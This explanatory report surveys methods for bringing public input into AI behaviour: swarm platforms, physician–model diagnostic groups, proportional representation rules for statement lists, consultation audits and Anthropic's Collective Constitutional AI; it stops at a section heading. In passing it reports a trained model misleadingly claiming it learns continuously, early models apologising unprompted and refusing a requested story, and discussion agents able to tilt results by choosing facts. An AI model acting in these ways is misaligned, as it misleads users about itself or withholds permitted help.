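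The best way to choose and weight participants also depends on whether the question is about facts or values. For a factual question, it makes sense to give more weight to people who have been right before. There is no such record of being right for a question about values, and organisers who look for one can end up favouring people who agree with them, as OpenAI may have done when it screened InstructGPT's contractors.

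### How a swarm reaches a decision

Unanimous AI, an American company founded in 2014, built the best-known platforms for human swarming. It took the idea from honeybees. To choose a new nesting site, hundreds of scout bees "dance" for competing locations until one wins.

*Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's original method. Participants see a set of options and a shared marker. Each person uses a mouse or touchscreen to control a small magnet, which pulls the marker towards the option they prefer. Everyone pulls at once and can change direction as the marker moves, while an algorithm infers from their behaviour how strongly each person feels. Participants can choose, rank or rate the fixed options, but they cannot propose new ones or explain their choices.

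The conversational version, on a platform called Thinkscape, was meant to fix this. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, explain how it works:

1. The software splits a crowd into small groups, usually of four to seven people, who discuss a question by text.
2. An AI agent in each group follows the discussion and picks out the main points.
3. The agents pass these points to other groups, where the local agent puts them forward as part of the conversation. A matchmaking program decides which groups receive what.
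4. Throughout the discussion, the software estimates from people's messages how much conviction there is behind each answer.
5. When time runs out, the answer with the most conviction wins.

This is a clever solution to the problem of group size. Each participant talks to only a few people, but an argument from any group can in principle reach all the others. In a deliberative poll, arguments mostly stay within the group where they were made.

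### What the experiments found

The table gives the main results for Thinkscape. In the baseball experiment, the AI agents instead searched the web and added facts to the discussion.

| Task | Participants | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test | groups of about 35, plus 35 people tested alone | 80.5% correct | 45.7% for the average individual, 64.1% for a simulated vote |
| Fantasy football | 25 to 30 a week for 11 weeks | 86.8 points | 77.2 for the median individual, 74.2 for the most popular picks |
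| Counting gumballs in a photograph | about 240 | half the survey's error | a survey of the same people |
| Picking baseball winners | 24 to 32 in each of five sessions, in teams of 4 or 5 | 76.4% correct | 60.0% for teams without an AI agent |

In the IQ test, pooling individual answers accounts for about half of the improvement. The researchers drew people at random from the 35 who had worked alone, put them into imaginary subgroups and took the most popular answer in each, then the most popular across subgroups. This raised the score from 45.7% to 64.1% without anyone talking. Discussion, the AI agents or the conviction scores must explain the rest. Nobody tested small groups that talked without agents, so it's unclear how much the swarm added. The paper also doesn't report how many groups of 35 took part.

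A different weakness of the fantasy football study is that participants always picked players alone first, so they had already thought about the choices when they picked as a swarm. Still, the swarm and the popular vote chose the same player in 40 of 55 cases, and in the other 15 the swarm's player scored more 13 times. The popular vote did worse than the median individual.

The baseball experiment in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) had the best controls. For each question, the researchers randomly gave half the teams an agent, then switched which half had one. The agents helped teams pick winners, though the improvement in the simple count of correct picks was only borderline significant. They made no clear difference to predictions of total runs, which the researchers think is because participants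 were mostly guessing.

That experiment tests the value of extra facts more than the value of a varied crowd. The agents wrote 18% of the messages in their rooms and decided which facts the group was missing. This is fairly harmless for baseball, but in a discussion about medical chatbots, an agent that kept supplying statistics on misdiagnosis and none on travel times could tilt the result.

All of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the product. Three of the four authors on each of the three papers worked for Unanimous AI, and the fourth was Ganesh Mani of Carnegie Mellon University. Neither the IQ paper nor the baseball paper names an outside funder. The football paper also cites studies of the marker method with researchers at MIT and Stanford. It reports that swarms of traders forecast 36% more accurately than a survey and swarms of doctors made 33% fewer diagnostic errors,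 but it gives no sample sizes. *Sales Forecasting, Polls vs Swarms*, by Willcox, Rosenberg and Schumann, makes a similar comparison for sales of new products. Independent teams would need to repeat these experiments before anyone could be confident about the size of the gains.

### Doctors and language models together

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of what diversity adds, using 2,133 written medical cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors. Experts had determined the correct diagnosis for each case before anyone tried it. About 3,700 physicians, most still in training, had given 40,762 responses, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers then asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to each list the five most likely diagnoses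 for every case.

The researchers simulated groups by pooling these separate answers, with no discussion between participants. A diagnosis got 1 point for each list that put it first, ½ for second place, ⅓ for third and so on, and lists from more accurate sources got more weight. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot and then heart failure. With equal weights, the clot scores 1.5, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the group ranks the clot first.

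Groups that combined physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a single physician improved the results of all five models, even though four of them were better than the average physician. This happened because physicians and models failed on different cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models were more likely to agree with each other than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

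Adding one of the two best models to a group of a few doctors helped more than adding another doctor. So a crowd improves more by adding members who make different mistakes than by adding more of the same kind. This is much better evidence for cognitive diversity than the swarm experiments provide. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and a physician's help may improve newer ones less. The cases were also chosen partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics.

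The study wasn't designed to test fairness. Some language models have repeated false, race-based ideas about medicine, and if doctors share a bias with the models, pooling their answers could strengthen it. The study also covers only diagnosis. Two doctors and a model may all be right that a 90-year-old has cancer, but whether she should have surgery depends partly on what she wants from the time she has left, which adding more diagnosticians can't determine.

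### What happens to people who still disagree?

In an accurate swarm, some people should change their minds. On one question in the IQ test, a wrong answer had the most support at first, and the correct one took the lead for good only after 106 seconds. Anyone who spotted the right pattern could point to it in the picture, and the others could check it. A remote resident who wants direct answers can explain why, but she has no comparable way to prove she is right. If she gives way, organisers can't tell whether anyone persuaded her, which was also a problem with deliberative polls.

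The marker method makes this even harder to tell. Somebody whose favourite is losing has reason to pull towards the less bad of the two leading options. This can produce a sensible compromise. For example, the city and remote residents might all end up pulling towards a chatbot that asks whether the user can reach a doctor. But organisers can't tell from the final answer alone how many people preferred it and how many settled for it.

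Strength of conviction counts for more than it would in a simple vote. Suppose 25 people mildly prefer a cautious chatbot and 10 strongly prefer a direct one. If the software scored mild support as 2 and strong support as 6, the totals would be 50 for caution and 60 for directness, so the 10 would win. The IQ paper doesn't give the actual formula, which may be more complicated. Weighting conviction has some merit when the 10 have far more at stake. But Thinkscape estimates conviction from what people type, so a person who writes bluntly may well count for more than one who hedges out of politeness, whatever each has at stake.

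Combining the scores can hide disagreement altogether. In the baseball experiment, the software placed each group on a scale from −2 (a big win for one team) to +2 (a big win for the other). Four people split evenly between the two big wins would average 0, as would four people split evenly between the two narrow wins. This is fine for forecasting, because neither group has produced a useful prediction. But a developer deciding how cautious a chatbot should be would need to know which of the two groups they were dealing with.

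The conversational version has one advantage for small minorities, which is that agents can introduce an idea to groups where nobody has yet argued for it, as they did with answers in the IQ test. A lone remote resident's point about distance could spread in the same way and be considered by hundreds of people. However, Rosenberg and colleagues say that strongly supported ideas generally spread faster, and hers would start with one supporter. The platform also records arguments for and against each option, so organisers could publish the losing side's reasons.

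Some of the company's studies involve questions without a correct answer. In one, 80 people discussed candidates for US political office. Within six minutes they converged on a favourite and produced more than 200 reasons for supporting that person. The researchers count this as a success, but people with other favourites could equally have stopped arguing. In another study, groups of 48 discussed AI's effect on jobs. They wrote 51% more than people in an ordinary chatroom, and the gap between the most and least talkative was 37% smaller. This is good evidence that more people spoke up, but it doesn't show whether the result reflected what they said.

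*Artificial Swarms find Social Optima* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2018) comes closest to answering this question. According to Unanimous AI's *New Study Shows that Swarming is Superior to Voting*, the study compared swarms with three voting methods on 100 questions designed to create conflicting interests within a group, and swarms had a significant advantage. A social optimum usually means the option with the highest total satisfaction, but that option can leave a minority badly off. Suppose 940 city residents rate the cautious chatbot 8 out of 10 and the compromise 7, while 60 remote residents rate the cautious chatbot 1 and the compromise 7. The cautious chatbot wins by 7,580 points to 7,000, although it is close to useless for the 60 remote residents.

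None of the swarm results described above measures output representation, though a study that does may exist among the company's many publications. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could privately write down what they want and why, before and after the session, and researchers could check which of those views and reasons appear in the result.

For now, swarms look most useful for the factual part of a decision. For example, a swarm of doctors might estimate how often a direct answer would harm someone who can't reach a clinic. How much of that risk to accept is a separate question. The people who would bear the risk should answer it individually, so that organisers can see how much their answers differ.

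## How can representation of a crowd's views be measured?

Arguments about whether a crowd is representative are usually about its members. Redman, in *How representative is it really?*, lists three complaints that critics make about mini-publics: the samples are small, many people don't respond, and the members poorly reflect combinations of traits. An organiser could fix all three and still ignore half the participants' answers. The process would score just as well on sample match, which only describes who took part. Measuring output representation requires comparing the result with what the participants wanted.

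### Scoring a list of statements

Suppose 100 people vote on statements about a medical chatbot, and the developer will keep five of the statements. Seventy-six people live near a clinic and approve five statements in favor of caution, A to E. The other 24 live far from one and approve only statement X, that caution should depend on whether the user can reach a doctor.

Approval share is the percentage of participants who approve a statement. Statements A to E each have 76% and statement X has 24%, so a developer who keeps the five most approved statements will leave out X.

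The lowest approval across groups is a statement's approval share in whichever group likes it least. It is related to Polis's group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' approval rates together. The result depends heavily on how the organisers define the groups. If they compare 50 men with 50 women, and 12 of each live far from a clinic, A still gets 76% and X still gets 24%. If they compare people near a clinic with people far from one, all six statements score zero, because everyone in one group or the other rejects each one.

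Revel and colleagues give an extreme example of what can go wrong. Twelve people form two groups of six. The same two people, one from each group, approve of three comments that nobody else likes. Every other comment is popular in one group but has no support in the other. If an organiser scores each comment by its approval in the group that likes it least and picks the top three, the other ten people will approve of none of the chosen comments.

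Both of these measures score statements one at a time. The unrepresentation rate scores the whole list. It is the percentage of participants who approve none of the selected items:

*U* = 100 × (participants who approve nothing on the list) / (all participants)

For the list A to E, *U* is 24%. If the developer replaces E with X, *U* falls to zero. The total number of approvals also drops, from 380 to 328, but the people near a clinic keep four of the five statements they liked, and the others gain the only one they wanted.

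### Which groups have a claim to a place?

A developer can't always reduce the unrepresentation rate to zero, because some people may approve nothing that anyone else approves. Justified representation, from the theory of electing committees, is a more limited guarantee. If *n* people choose a list of *k* items, each item's fair share of the crowd is *n*/*k* people. In every group of at least that size whose members all approve the same item, at least one member must approve something on the list.

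In the example, *n*/*k* is 100/5 = 20. The 24 people all approve X, so they qualify, and because they approve nothing else, the list must include X. A group of 15 would be too small to qualify. A group of 30 people who dislike the whole list for 30 different reasons would not qualify either, because there is no statement that they all approve.

One satisfied member is a very weak requirement for a group of exactly 20. It is slightly stronger for larger groups, because the rule also covers every subgroup of 20 or more. If only one of the 24 approved another statement on the list, the remaining 23 would still be a large enough group with no approved statement on the list, so X would still have to go in. The developer can leave X out only if at least five of the 24 approve something else on the list, which could still leave 19 people with no statement they approve there.

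The length of the list therefore determines how large a minority must be to have a claim. With seven places instead of five, the threshold falls to about 14.3 and the group of 15 gets a claim. In the first version of the clinic example, 60 of 1,000 participants backed the statement about distance, and the developer kept ten statements. The threshold was 100, so justified representation wouldn't have protected their statement. The developer would have had to keep at least 17 statements for the group to have a claim.

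It is easy to check whether a list meets the condition. For each statement that isn't on it, count the people who approve that statement and approve nothing on the list. If any count reaches *n*/*k*, the list fails. A simple procedure, called GreedyCC, builds a list that passes:

1. Look only at people who don't yet approve anything on the list, and find the statement that most of them approve.
2. If at least *n*/*k* of them approve it, add it and go back to step 1.
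3. Otherwise, fill the remaining places by whatever score the organisers prefer, such as approval share.

Here the procedure would add A, which covers 76 people, then X, which covers the other 24, and then three more of the caution statements. Step 2 can't run out of places, because each statement it adds accounts for at least 20 new people and there are only 100.

The weakness is in step 3, where everyone approves something once A and X are on the list, so the developer could fill the other three places with statements that nobody likes. Balanced justified representation fixes this by assigning each participant to one statement on the list, with the number of people per statement as equal as possible. No group of *n*/*k* or more people who all approve the same statement may then all be assigned to statements they don't approve.

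If the list includes three unpopular statements, 20 people are assigned to A, 20 to X, and 60 have to be assigned to statements they reject. At least 56 of those 60 approve B, so the list fails. If B, C and D replace the three unpopular statements, only four people are assigned to a statement they reject, and the list passes.

### Campus protests on Remesh

Revel and colleagues tested justified representation on real comments. The comments came from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, where about 300 Americans per session answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. For each question, the researchers chose sets of eight comments under three rules, each with and without a guarantee of justified representation. The first rule took the comments with the most approvals. The second scored each comment by its lowest approval among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning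 participants. The third ignored votes and used Google's Perspective API to score each comment's text for qualities such as curiosity, reasoning and respect.

| Rule | Unrepresented | Unrepresented with the guarantee | Questions (of 10) where the rule met the guarantee unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 18% | 5% | 3 |
| Lowest approval across political groups | 15% | 4% | 5 |
| Text score | 5% | 2% | 10 |

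The guarantee helped under every rule, and the lists lost only about 5% of their total approvals under the first rule and about 6% of their score under the second. In theory the loss can be far larger. But if a crowd divides into *g* groups, each with a comment that all its members approve, then *g* places are enough to give everyone a comment they approve, and the rest can go to the highest scorers. With two groups and eight places, the list keeps at least three-quarters of the best possible score. The protest data was close to this case, as one or two comments were enough to meet the condition on every question.

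The text score did best, which is surprising because it isn't based on who approves what. Revel and colleagues suggest that qualities like respect may appeal to a wider range of people than a compromise between three political groups does. Another possible explanation they mention is that Remesh's model predicted most of the votes. If the model predicts more approval for longer comments, and the text score also favours them, the score and the predicted votes would agree for reasons unrelated to what people think.

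The results also show that the two measures can differ widely. On the question of how campus administrators had handled the protests, the list chosen by lowest group approval satisfied justified representation, but 23% of the 308 participants approved none of its comments. That is about 70 people, which is more than the threshold of 39. Justified representation did not require the list to include a comment for them because no single comment had the approval of 39 of them.

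### Can one rule do well on everything?

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared more rules on six of the same questions. They called two questions controversial, because a random choice of five opinions left more than 20% of people unrepresented, and four consensual, because it left fewer than 5%. They scored each rule on five measures:

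- the unrepresentation rate for all participants
- the unrepresentation rate in the median political group
- consensus, meaning the best score that any selected opinion achieves for lowest approval across political groups
- the coverage gap, meaning how differently people voted on the most neglected opinion and on the selected opinion most like it
- redundancy, meaning the share of selected opinions that nearly duplicate others on the list

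Their own rule, DiverseBJR, adds a preference for dissimilar opinions to balanced justified representation. No rule won on every measure.

| Rule | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Simple to run | Left as many people unrepresented as random choice did, or more |
| Bridging across political groups | Highest consensus | Needs to know participants' politics |
| Diversity | Smallest coverage gap and least redundancy | No guarantee for large groups |
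| Justified representation, plain or balanced | Large early gains in representation | Diversity can overtake it on longer lists |
| DiverseBJR | Usually the best representation with two or three opinions | Less consensus than bridging |

The first row is the most useful for organisers, because picking the most popular opinions is the obvious approach. On a controversial question, the same people tend to approve of the popular opinions, so each extra one adds approvals without representing anyone new.

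There is less evidence for the new rule. It comes mainly from two controversial questions, one of which had only 105 participants. The rule also defines near-duplicates very loosely. With the setting Hafid and colleagues used, two opinions could count as near-duplicates even if 80% of participants voted differently on them, though the researchers also tested other settings. They found similar patterns in data from the Habermas Machine's online assembly, where all the votes were real. But those groups had only five people and five opinions each, and a list that short doesn't need an algorithm to shorten it.

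### Having a model write the list

All these rules choose among statements that participants wrote, and perhaps nobody wrote the one that would have suited the remote residents best. Generative social choice treats every possible statement as a candidate and uses a language model to search among them. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), the model predicted how much each participant would like a given statement, based on what that person had written, and wrote new statements meant to please as many members of a group as possible. If the model did both perfectly, the final list would satisfy balanced justified representation. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the method produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

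Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in a sequel with the same main title. Their version limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and each participant controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and 160 words, each person has two words to spend, so a 30-word statement needs 15 supporters. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes candidate statements, aiming for ones that many of the remaining participants would rate highly.
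2. It predicts each remaining participant's rating of each candidate.
3. If the most popular candidate has enough supporters to pay for its length, it goes on the list, and the supporters who paid for it drop out.
4. If not, the software tries longer statements, and then accepts lower ratings.

Balance matters more when statements can vary in length. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one short statement for each side satisfies plain justified representation, but a reader would think the crowd was evenly split. The balanced version gives nine-tenths of the words to the majority's opinion.

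Boehmer and colleagues also calculated the effect of the model's mistakes. If its statements get only 80% of the support that the best possible statement would have got, a group has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of its claim. In the example of 100 people and five places, the threshold rises from 20 people to 25, so groups of 20 to 24 can no longer be sure of theirs.

The PROSE software was tested on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' average estimated satisfaction was 3.4 to 3.9, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. PROSE also had fewer violations of balanced justified representation than those methods on every dataset, but between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements sampled would still have given a large enough group grounds to object.

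Nobody asked the reviewers or residents what they thought of the lists. GPT-4o, which wrote the statements, also estimated the satisfaction scores. Boehmer and colleagues used a separate, more elaborate prompt for the scores so that PROSE would not be evaluated by its own predictions. But the two prompts' predictions correlated only weakly, so at least one must be a poor guide to what people want. On the obesity drug, a model that guessed what patients would say without reading any reviews scored 3.15, against 3.39 for PROSE, a difference that could be due to chance. The method is promising, but its guarantee depends on the model predicting people's satisfaction accurately, which remains unproven until real participants rate the results.

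### Auditing when nobody has voted

In a deliberative poll, participants propose far more questions for the experts than there is time to answer, and they don't vote on each other's questions. To audit the selection without votes, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, assume that the more a question resembles the one a participant proposed, the more that participant likes it. They measure resemblance with a model that turns each question into a list of numbers.

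A group then has a complaint if every member's own question is closer than some cut-off to a question that was left out, while none of them is that close to anything on the list. The audit finds the largest such group and divides its size by *n*/*k*:

*α* = (size of the largest group with a complaint) × *k* / *n*

*α* gives more information than a pass or fail. With 200 participants and ten questions, *n*/*k* is 20. If the largest group with a complaint has 30 people, *α* is 1.5 and the list violates justified representation. If it has ten, *α* is 0.5 and the list protects even groups half the usual size of 20.

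De and colleagues applied the audit to past Stanford deliberations on democratic reform and generative AI. They compared the questions a moderator had picked with two alternatives. In one, an optimisation program chose the most representative set of participants' own questions. In the other, a language model wrote new questions that combined several people's concerns. Both alternatives were generally more representative than the moderator's choice, and neither consistently beat the other. When the two are similarly representative, organisers have good reason to prefer participants' own questions, because people can see that nobody has rewritten what they asked.

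The comparison is a little unfair to the moderators, because the optimisation program chose questions to get the best possible *α*, while a moderator may have wanted questions that were clear or that the panel's experts could answer. The measure of resemblance is also imperfect. On a public set of question pairs that people had marked as duplicates or not, a true duplicate scored higher than a non-duplicate about 87% of the time. Still, the audit costs little to run and takes no time from participants. De and colleagues have built it into the Stanford platform, which had hosted more than 30,000 people by 2025, according to Gelauff and colleagues.

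Similar methods can check a written summary. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, used one on Canada's consultation about its national AI strategy, which drew responses from 11,383 people. The government processed the responses with language models and human reviewers. Mahajan studied two topics, education (about 2,500 usable responses) and trust (about 2,750). He scored each response by its similarity to the closest of the six sentences in the official summary, and counted a person as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust.

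Those two percentages mean little on their own. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people will fall more than one standard deviation below the average, however good or bad the summary is. The makeup of the excluded group is more revealing. On education, the summary excluded none of the 335 people whose responses were about workforce skills, but 79% of the 173 who criticised how schools adopt technology. On trust, it excluded 88% of a group of 193 who distrusted both the technology and its oversight.

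Mahajan also found that six responses drawn at random covered the participants better than the official summary did, with an average similarity of 0.565 against 0.514 on education. Style may explain part of that gap, because members of the public write more like each other than like a government department. He found that a response's length and tone affected its score too. A low score therefore can't prove that the summary omitted someone's view, but officials can use it to choose which responses to reread. In this consultation, which was about AI and was summarised with AI's help, the low-scoring responses came largely from people who doubted AI.

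### Comparing a model's answers with the public's

When the result is a model's behaviour rather than a list that can be checked, one way to measure representation is to compare the model's answers to survey questions with people's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions taken from opinion surveys, and a score called alignment for how closely the two sets of answers match.

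Survey answers usually have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone in the survey chose the first, a model that chose the second would be closer to them than one that chose the fourth, but a measure that only counted mismatches would treat both as completely wrong. The alignment score instead uses the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the least work needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step costs 0.1, and moving them two steps costs 0.2. For a question with *N* ordered answers, the score is:

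score = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

The researchers average this over many questions. A score of 1 means the two sets of answers match exactly, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

Suppose people split evenly over four answers and a model always gives the third. To match the model:

- the 25% who chose the first answer move two steps, which costs 0.50
- the 25% who chose the second move one step, which costs 0.25
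- the 25% who chose the third stay where they are
- the 25% who chose the fourth move one step, which costs 0.25

*W* is 1, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Three-quarters of people chose an answer that the model never gives, so this score does not mean two-thirds agreement. A model can score fairly well by always choosing an answer near the middle. If this model always gave the fourth answer instead, it would match just as many people but score only 0.5.

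The score is more useful for making comparisons than for judging a model on its own. Researchers can calculate it separately for different groups, to see whose answers a model is closest to, or for two versions of a model, such as one trained on principles from the public and one trained on the developer's own. But the score only measures how a model answers survey questions, which may differ from how it treats users. For example, a chatbot's survey answers could exactly match the public's views on medical caution even if it told every user to see a doctor.

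### Intensity, missing options and missing people

Approval votes don't record how much people care. Suppose the 24 remote residents also approve a statement that the chatbot should be polite. If that statement is on the list, they all count as represented and X loses its claim to a place, although politeness doesn't help someone who can't reach a doctor. Graded ratings would be better, and PROSE and the question audit both allow them, but both infer the ratings from what people wrote, and someone who cares deeply may write only a line.

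Most of these measures also don't account for options that nobody proposed. If the developer had asked only whether the chatbot should be more or less cautious, all 24 might have approved "less", and a list of both answers would have counted as representing everyone. De and colleagues acknowledge that a set of questions can pass their audit even if a large group would have preferred a question that no participant thought of. A language model can write some of the missing options, but it works from what participants have already said. OpinionQA has the same limit, because the people who wrote the survey chose the answers.

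People who never took part are the hardest to account for, because measures based on participants' votes or comments treat the participants as the whole public. If the 24 remote residents had never joined, statements A to E would have pleased everyone who voted, and the unrepresentation rate would have fallen from 24% to zero.

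## What changed when developers put public input into their models?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether public input changes a model. They trained one small model on principles that about a thousand Americans had written and voted on, and another on Anthropic's own principles. In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers, then used the rankings to propose changes to its rules.

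### Recruiting for Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first project, for which the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The sample had no target for race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't track it.

The organisers also screened for familiarity with AI, inviting only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, many submissions were spam or off topic. The researchers assumed the screening wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product haven't talked about it in the past month, so the screening may have excluded far more than the other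 42%.

People who know AI well may also want different things from it. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 70% of those who didn't use AI were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The question was about AI's effects on society rather than how a chatbot should behave, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that people who follow AI news can represent everyone else.

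Polis found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, which makes 1,094 participants instead of the published 1,002. According to a caption in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's web page about the project, the group sizes come from the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants, which likely explains the difference. The total of 38,252 votes probably comes from the raw data too, because it works out at just under 35 votes each for 1,094 people, which is closer to the published average of 34 than the 38 each for 1,002.

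### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators kept 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants contributed. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements. They also removed demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity or denying access to people with criminal records. This was reasonable for the experiment, but it meant participants could influence only how the chatbot talked, not who could use it.

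The team ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, Polis's score for agreement across opinion groups. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and went down the ranking until they had 95 from the public. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length because they didn't know whether the training method would work on a very different one. The length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how much agreement a public statement needed, and the last one included scored 0.723.

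A statement needed about 85% support in each group to make the cut, if both groups supported it equally. One approved by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group would miss the cut, despite having 89% support overall.

One statement that failed was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution includes milder versions of both ideas, that the model should encourage the common good and respect human autonomy. It doesn't rank them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. This is a serious gap, because people often share values but disagree about which should give way. In the clinic example, nearly everyone would want the chatbot to be helpful and avoid harm, but city and remote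 residents disagree about what it should do when it can't be sure of both.

The researchers saw little polarisation among participants. They measured it for each statement with an index:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

Scores range from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, the score when, for example, 85% agree, 10% disagree and 5% pass. Much of this agreement probably comes from the general wording of the statements, since few people would vote against a statement that AI should tell the truth. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

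The organisers also wrote 21 seed statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. They doubt that the seeds affected the outcome, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. However, at least nine of the 21 are in the final constitution, alone or merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution. One of those five, about being "least threatening or aggressive", has the same wording in both constitutions. Participants might well have written something similar without the seeds, but the overlap isn't evidence that they would have. The organisers had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final text.

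### What the public constitution added and left out

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both the public's constitution and Anthropic's own. The public's has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58, and the researchers estimate that about half the concepts overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand. Its principles are more likely than Anthropic's to describe good behaviour to encourage rather than bad behaviour to avoid. It also includes principles without a close match in Anthropic's list, such as adapting to people with disabilities, giving balanced information that reflects all sides, and being creative.

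Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. The public constitution had none, although one of the seed statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives. Replacing a company's principles with a crowd's can therefore remove protections for people who weren't in the crowd.

The public constitution also has no equivalent of Anthropic's principle against offering medical advice. The remote residents in the clinic example might welcome this omission. But the lack of a ban is not an instruction to answer directly, and none of the researchers' benchmarks measured how often a model gives medical advice.

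Several of the public's principles are too vague to give much guidance. One asks for the response that is "most worthwhile", and another for the one that is "most acceptable". The model that applies these principles during training would have to use its own standard of what is worthwhile or acceptable.

### How the two models differed

The researchers trained a "Public" model and a "Standard" model, each the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. They used the same data, settings and random seed for both, and changed only the constitution. InstructGPT lacked this comparison. The experiment's main weakness is that they trained only one model on each constitution, so it's hard to know how much two models trained on the *same* constitution would have differed.

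They also used the same training prompts for both models. Anthropic later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. A principle about disability can't have much effect if few of the prompts are about disability.

Early versions of both models were irritating. One answered "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data about harmlessness. The fix was sensible, but it also set the balance between helpfulness and caution, which people disagree about, without public input.

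The finished models were about equally capable:

| Test | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points convert people's choices between two models into a rating. A lead of 22 points means people would choose the Standard model as more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe that difference as only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's web page reports no significant difference. Paid raters from another company made these choices, so the results don't show whether the people who voted on the principles would have liked the model.

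Two of the researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it wasn't, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The Standard model wrote a very scary story about death when asked, but the Public model refused, presumably because one of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary".

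Other answers suggest that the principles didn't always work as intended. The public constitution favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was continuously learning and that more data made it smarter, which is misleading at best. The Standard model's reply, that conversations didn't change its knowledge, was more accurate. The researchers also asked the Public model whether it agreed with its own principle of avoiding information it wasn't confident about. They count its reply as agreement, but the reply praised accuracy and then argued that withholding uncertain information "could limit transparency". Hand-picked examples like these show that the constitution affected the model's answers, but not how often it did so or how faithfully the answers reflected it.

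### Less stereotyping and fewer opinions

The clearest measured difference was on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a passage doesn't give enough information to answer a question. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop, followed by a question about which of them struggled with the technology. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to know. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small.

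OpinionQA measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's. The Public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower on it than the Standard model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think the Public model lost points by declining to give an opinion more often, which it had probably learned to do from its principles about impartiality.

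The same habit might explain some of the improvement on BBQ, where declining to choose is the right answer when a passage doesn't include the relevant fact, such as who struggled with the phone. But almost everybody picks a side when a survey asks about gun laws, so a model readier to hold back would look less biased on BBQ and less representative on the survey. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the principles about accessibility and equal treatment may also have helped.

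The two results are weak evidence of whether the Public model reflects more diverse values. A model can avoid stereotypes about disabled people without taking any of their views into account. The lower OpinionQA score also does not show that the public's input failed, because participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, and one that does not express opinions is arguably what they wanted. Impartiality, which most participants valued, seems to have influenced the model, but there was no obvious way for the opinions they disagreed on to do the same.

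A model could also be impartial by explaining the reasons on each side instead of staying silent, which would preserve much more of the crowd's variety. The public constitution includes this approach in its principle about balanced information. OpinionQA can't show whether the model learned it, because a multiple-choice survey doesn't let the model answer with a fair summary of the debate.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

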